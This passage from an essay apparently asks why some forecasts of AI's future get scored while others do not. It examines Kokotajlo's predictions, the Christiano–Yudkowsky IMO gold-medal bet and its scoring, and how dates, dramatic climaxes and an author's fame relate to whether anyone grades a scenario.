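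In 2026 the magazine Asterisk published a second evaluation, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, in which Collier (2026) went through the essay with Kokotajlo and called his predictions "frighteningly accurate". He had foreseen that companies would shift their focus from bigger models to having models work longer before answering, often in groups that check one another's work. He also predicted American restrictions on selling chips to China, though he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022. He expected new chip factories much too soon, and thought AI companies would train their systems on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, programming and web research instead.

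Kokotajlo's biggest miss concerned culture. He had expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet by 2026, with American liberals and conservatives using entirely separate technology. Collier thought this basically hadn't happened. Kokotajlo agreed that he was probably wrong, but added that propaganda might be having as large an effect as he had predicted without anyone noticing, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. A reader then argued that Kokotajlo had been right, because flattering chatbots and recommendation systems influence people less visibly.

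In this case, three people couldn't agree on whether a dated prediction about slow cultural change had come true, even after its date had passed. They agreed that there would be separate internets if he had been right, and that there weren't, but they disagreed about how much influence AI had over public opinion. The evaluator on LessWrong had a similar impression of the earlier years, finding specific technical claims generally more accurate than claims about society. A date gets people to check such a prediction, but they may still have no way to measure whether it came true.

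"A History of the Future" would be a better test, since it covers 15 years and has a different author. Its first two years are nearly over, yet nobody seems to have published a scorecard.

### Takeovers without a year

Drama does not seem to be enough to get a future scored. People treat Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's dramatic accounts as predictions. Researchers in the 2020 survey put a probability on the "Superintelligence" scenario as a cause of catastrophe, and the founders of Mechanize criticised Yudkowsky and Soares for failing to predict anything that could be tested earlier. But there seems to be no well-known attempt so far to mark either book's story as right or wrong, perhaps because neither contains a prediction for 2026 or earlier.

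Yudkowsky has, however, competed with Christiano on a dated question. In 2021 they tried to find bets that would separate their views on AI development. Christiano expected fairly continuous progress, with weaker systems transforming the economy before stronger ones arrived, while Yudkowsky thought progress could be much more abrupt. This disagreement is about speed, so it isn't quite the same as the one about climaxes, but Christiano's position is close to the one behind Part I.

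In a discussion among Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger said he was confused about why it should matter that most innovations have little impact, because whether a powerful new algorithm is within reach is "just a fact about the physical world". If he is right, the years before such an algorithm is found could look the same whether or not it exists. Christiano could then make many predictions about those years that Yudkowsky had little reason to dispute, which would help explain why bets were hard to find.

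Christiano and Yudkowsky did disagree about mathematics. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a post from early 2022, Christiano put the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, by 2025 at 8%, and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as at least 16%. Christiano, the gradualist, did most of the work of turning the disagreement into a forecast. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he explained that he had raised his estimate after looking at actual problems and medal thresholds. He also supplied the definition of success and said that Yudkowsky hadn't clarified it further.

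OpenAI announced a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad on 19 July 2025, according to a comment under *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the three researchers responsible describe reaching this result in two months with general reasoning methods and without specialised proof software. Their model couldn't solve the sixth problem, so the result didn't settle the related question of whether AI would solve the hardest problem, which Christiano had given a 4% chance.

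The outcome favoured Yudkowsky, whose Brier score was 0.71 against Christiano's 0.85 (lower is better). Both scores are poor because both men thought a gold medal unlikely. Christiano had agreed in advance that winning would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit. A bit is a doubling of the odds, and Yudkowsky's probability was twice Christiano's (log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1). Someone who had trusted the two equally on this kind of question should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned only log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about 0.13 bits, for being slightly more confident that none would.

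Christiano hoped to settle the bet by asking whether an AI built before the Olympiad could win gold, since developers might otherwise tailor a system to the published problems. Traders on the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* disagreed about how strictly to apply that condition. One worried that somebody would concede the bet on its exact terms but still claim to have been right in spirit.

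The result is little evidence for or against a takeover or Part I, because a gold medal is compatible with both. Christiano and Yudkowsky are each known for an undated account of how AI could go wrong, Christiano's largely without a climax and Yudkowsky's with one. Nobody seems to have scored either account, but as soon as the two men put a date on a question, other people opened a market on it and argued over how it should be judged.

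### Dates, fame and the wish to be checked

Of the ten works in the table, four have a scorecard or a market, and all four have dates. If scoring had nothing to do with dates, the probability that all four would be among the five dated works would be 5/210, or about 2%. Two of the four have a climax, a split that chance could easily produce. Adding Karnofsky's story and Hanson's book would slightly strengthen the link between dates and scoring, since both are undated and neither appears to have been scored.

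That 2% deserves little weight, because the ten works aren't a random sample. People chose to write about them, mostly because they were famous, and the same person led the work on two of the four that were scored. Comparisons within one author's work are more persuasive. Kokotajlo wrote dated futures with and without a climax, and people graded both. Christiano and Yudkowsky dated their bet but not their larger stories, and people followed up only on the bet. Fame can't easily explain that difference, but a bet is also much shorter than a story and has an opponent who wants it settled.

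Forecasts with no story, and so no climax, can be scored too. The latest State of AI Report made nine predictions for 2027, which it will presumably grade as it did the previous 69. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) made ten predictions about what AI would do by the end of the year, in areas such as video, logistics and mathematics. It gave five of them a probability of about 80% and the other five about 20%, so a well-calibrated forecaster would expect five to come true. The author scored all ten in August.

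But these forecasters graded themselves, as Kokotajlo's team did, so a wish to be checked may explain both the dates and the grading. If so, adding dates to the Production Web wouldn't produce a scorecard unless Critch or somebody else already wanted one. The outside graders are the best evidence against this. The consultant who runs *AI 2027 Tracker* says he was struck by seeing vague fears become specific, falsifiable predictions, and began keeping a record because his friends outside technology dismissed the scenario. He also hopes the record will create a sense of urgency. *Checking in on AI-2027* was prompted by a scenario that "viscerally conveyed" how dangerous AI could be. The drama seems to have drawn at least one of these graders to the scenario, and the dates gave both of them something to check.

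Kokotajlo's later fame may partly explain why "What 2026 Looks Like" was evaluated. Collier introduced it to her readers as a work he wrote before "AI 2027", and might never have returned to it without that later work. The LessWrong evaluation doesn't mention "AI 2027" and used a model released in January 2025, so it may have come first. Even if it did, Eli Lifland, who became one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, helped with the evaluation.

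The graded claims from these works also fell due fairly soon. Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions all had deadlines within about five years, and people have so far graded "AI 2027" only on its first 19 months. Climax-free accounts tend to cover much longer periods. One paper, for example, gives dates for gradual disempowerment up to about 2049, but nobody could grade most of it yet. Perhaps people score claims that are due soon, and dated futures contain more of them.

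Nobody has graded "A History of the Future", even though it gives dates and some of them have passed, so dates alone aren't enough to get a scenario scored. The reason could be that it has no climax or that its author is less famous than Kokotajlo. To tell which, one would need a dated scenario with a climax, from about the same time and by an equally obscure author. If that scenario has been scored, the climax probably matters; if not, fame is the likelier explanation.

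One pair would still prove little, but a larger set may exist. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published "AI 2027", they planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes to the best alternative scenarios. Entries to such a competition would share a starting date and a subject, and most would have little-known authors. Somebody could sort the dated entries by whether they have a climax, record how many readers each had, and count in 2028 how many had been graded by anyone other than their authors. Ten of each kind would be too few. If nine of the twenty had been graded and the climax made no difference, six or more of the nine would still have a climax about 18% of the time.
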